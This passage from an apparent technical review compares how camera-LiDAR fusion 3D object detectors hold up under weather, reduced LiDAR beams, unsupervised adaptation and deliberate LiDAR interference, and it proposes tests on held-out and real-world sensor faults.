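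SARFusion scored 71.1 on clean data, 64.8 in simulated snow, 69.7 in rain, 69.2 in fog and 68.3 in strong sunlight. It led CMT, the best rival in the comparison, by 0.8 points on clean data and 7.8 in fog. However, Zhao and colleagues list CMT at 61.4 in fog and 66.3 in sunlight, while Dong and colleagues list it at 66.3 in fog and 63.6 in sunlight, so one of the papers may have put the scores in the wrong columns. If CMT did score 66.3 in fog, SARFusion's lead there shrinks to 2.9 points. BEVFusion with the Post Fusion Stabilizer scored 67.9 in fog and beat SARFusion in snow with 65.5.

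Zhao and colleagues didn't tune the detector for any particular weather, which makes their test stricter than one that uses the same kinds of damage as training. But they don't say which degradations they simulated in training, and they measured how much choosing between branches helps only on clean data, where the full system scored 71.1 and the fused branch alone scored 70.7. Testing the fused branch alone in fog would show how much the choice helps when it should matter most.

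### Using the camera to retrain a damaged LiDAR

If damage is permanent, engineers can use the undamaged sensor to adapt the network to the damage. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*, Yang (2026) of Delft University of Technology reduced the LiDAR in nuScenes from 32 beams to 8. UniBEV's mAP fell from 64.2 to 39.1, only 4 points above the 35.0 it reached with cameras alone. UniBEV scored 25.6 in Dong and colleagues' reduced-beam test. They label that test as 8 beams but also as their most severe level, which elsewhere means 4 beams. The lower score suggests they used 4.

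Yang compared two ways of adapting the LiDAR part of the network without human labels. In the first, the LiDAR part trained on the camera part's more confident object boxes as if they were labels. This raised the score with both sensors to 43.1. In the second, a network learned from clean data to predict the LiDAR grid from the camera grid, and the damaged LiDAR part trained to match the predictions. This lowered the score to 36.8.

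The LiDAR part also learned the camera's imprecise distances. After training on the camera's boxes, the LiDAR part alone found more objects within 4 metres of their true position, but its average position error rose from 0.44 to 0.61 metres. Yang adapted and tested the network on the same kind of damage, so the 4-point gain does not show whether adaptation helps with other faults.

Much of UniBEV's 25-point drop is probably due to poor transfer rather than the loss of information from the missing beams. FUTR3D, trained on cameras and a simulated 4-beam LiDAR, scored 58.0. The two detectors differ, but a network trained with labels on sparse scans can clearly do much better than UniBEV's 39.1. A company that expects its LiDARs to lose beams should therefore train on labelled recordings with beams deleted, as it would to prepare for a sparser LiDAR.

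### Deliberate interference

Interfering with one sensor can also defeat systems that fuse several. In *You Can't See Me*, Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2022) found that interfering with LiDAR alone lowered the obstacle detection rates of three camera-LiDAR fusion models by 43% to 76%. The cameras still worked, but the models relied too heavily on LiDAR to make up for its loss.

A second sensor therefore protects the car only if the system can still detect an obstacle when the first sensor's data is wrong. Average scores on random damage don't test this well, because an attacker can choose the sensor that the model relies on most. Keeping a separate camera detector would help, provided the car acts on its detections even when LiDAR detects nothing.

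### Real faults and unfamiliar damage

To find out whether missing-sensor training (modality dropout) helps with damage in general, researchers would need to test the network on faults it hasn't trained on. With eight kinds of simulated damage, they could train on seven, test on the eighth, and repeat this for each kind. They would train the same detector in four ways: on clean data, with modality dropout, on the seven kinds of damage, and with both dropout and damage. They would also need to compare these with a model that uses only the undamaged sensor and one trained on the eighth kind of damage.

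Suppose the eighth kind is fog on the camera lens, and the detector scores 50 after ordinary training, 51 with dropout and 58 after training on the other seven kinds. If a LiDAR-only model scores 60, the car would do better with the camera off. If a model trained on fogged images scores 66, the fogged camera still provides useful information, and the company should collect or simulate fogged images.

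The final test should use logged failures from real cars. Companies that operate fleets presumably have recordings of dirty lenses, knocked sensors and failing LiDARs, and maintenance records that show what was wrong. Annotators could label these recordings using the other sensors and the frames from before the fault, since the faulty sensor's data wouldn't be reliable enough. If the four training methods ranked the same on these recordings as on simulated damage, engineers could rely on the much cheaper simulations to choose between them.
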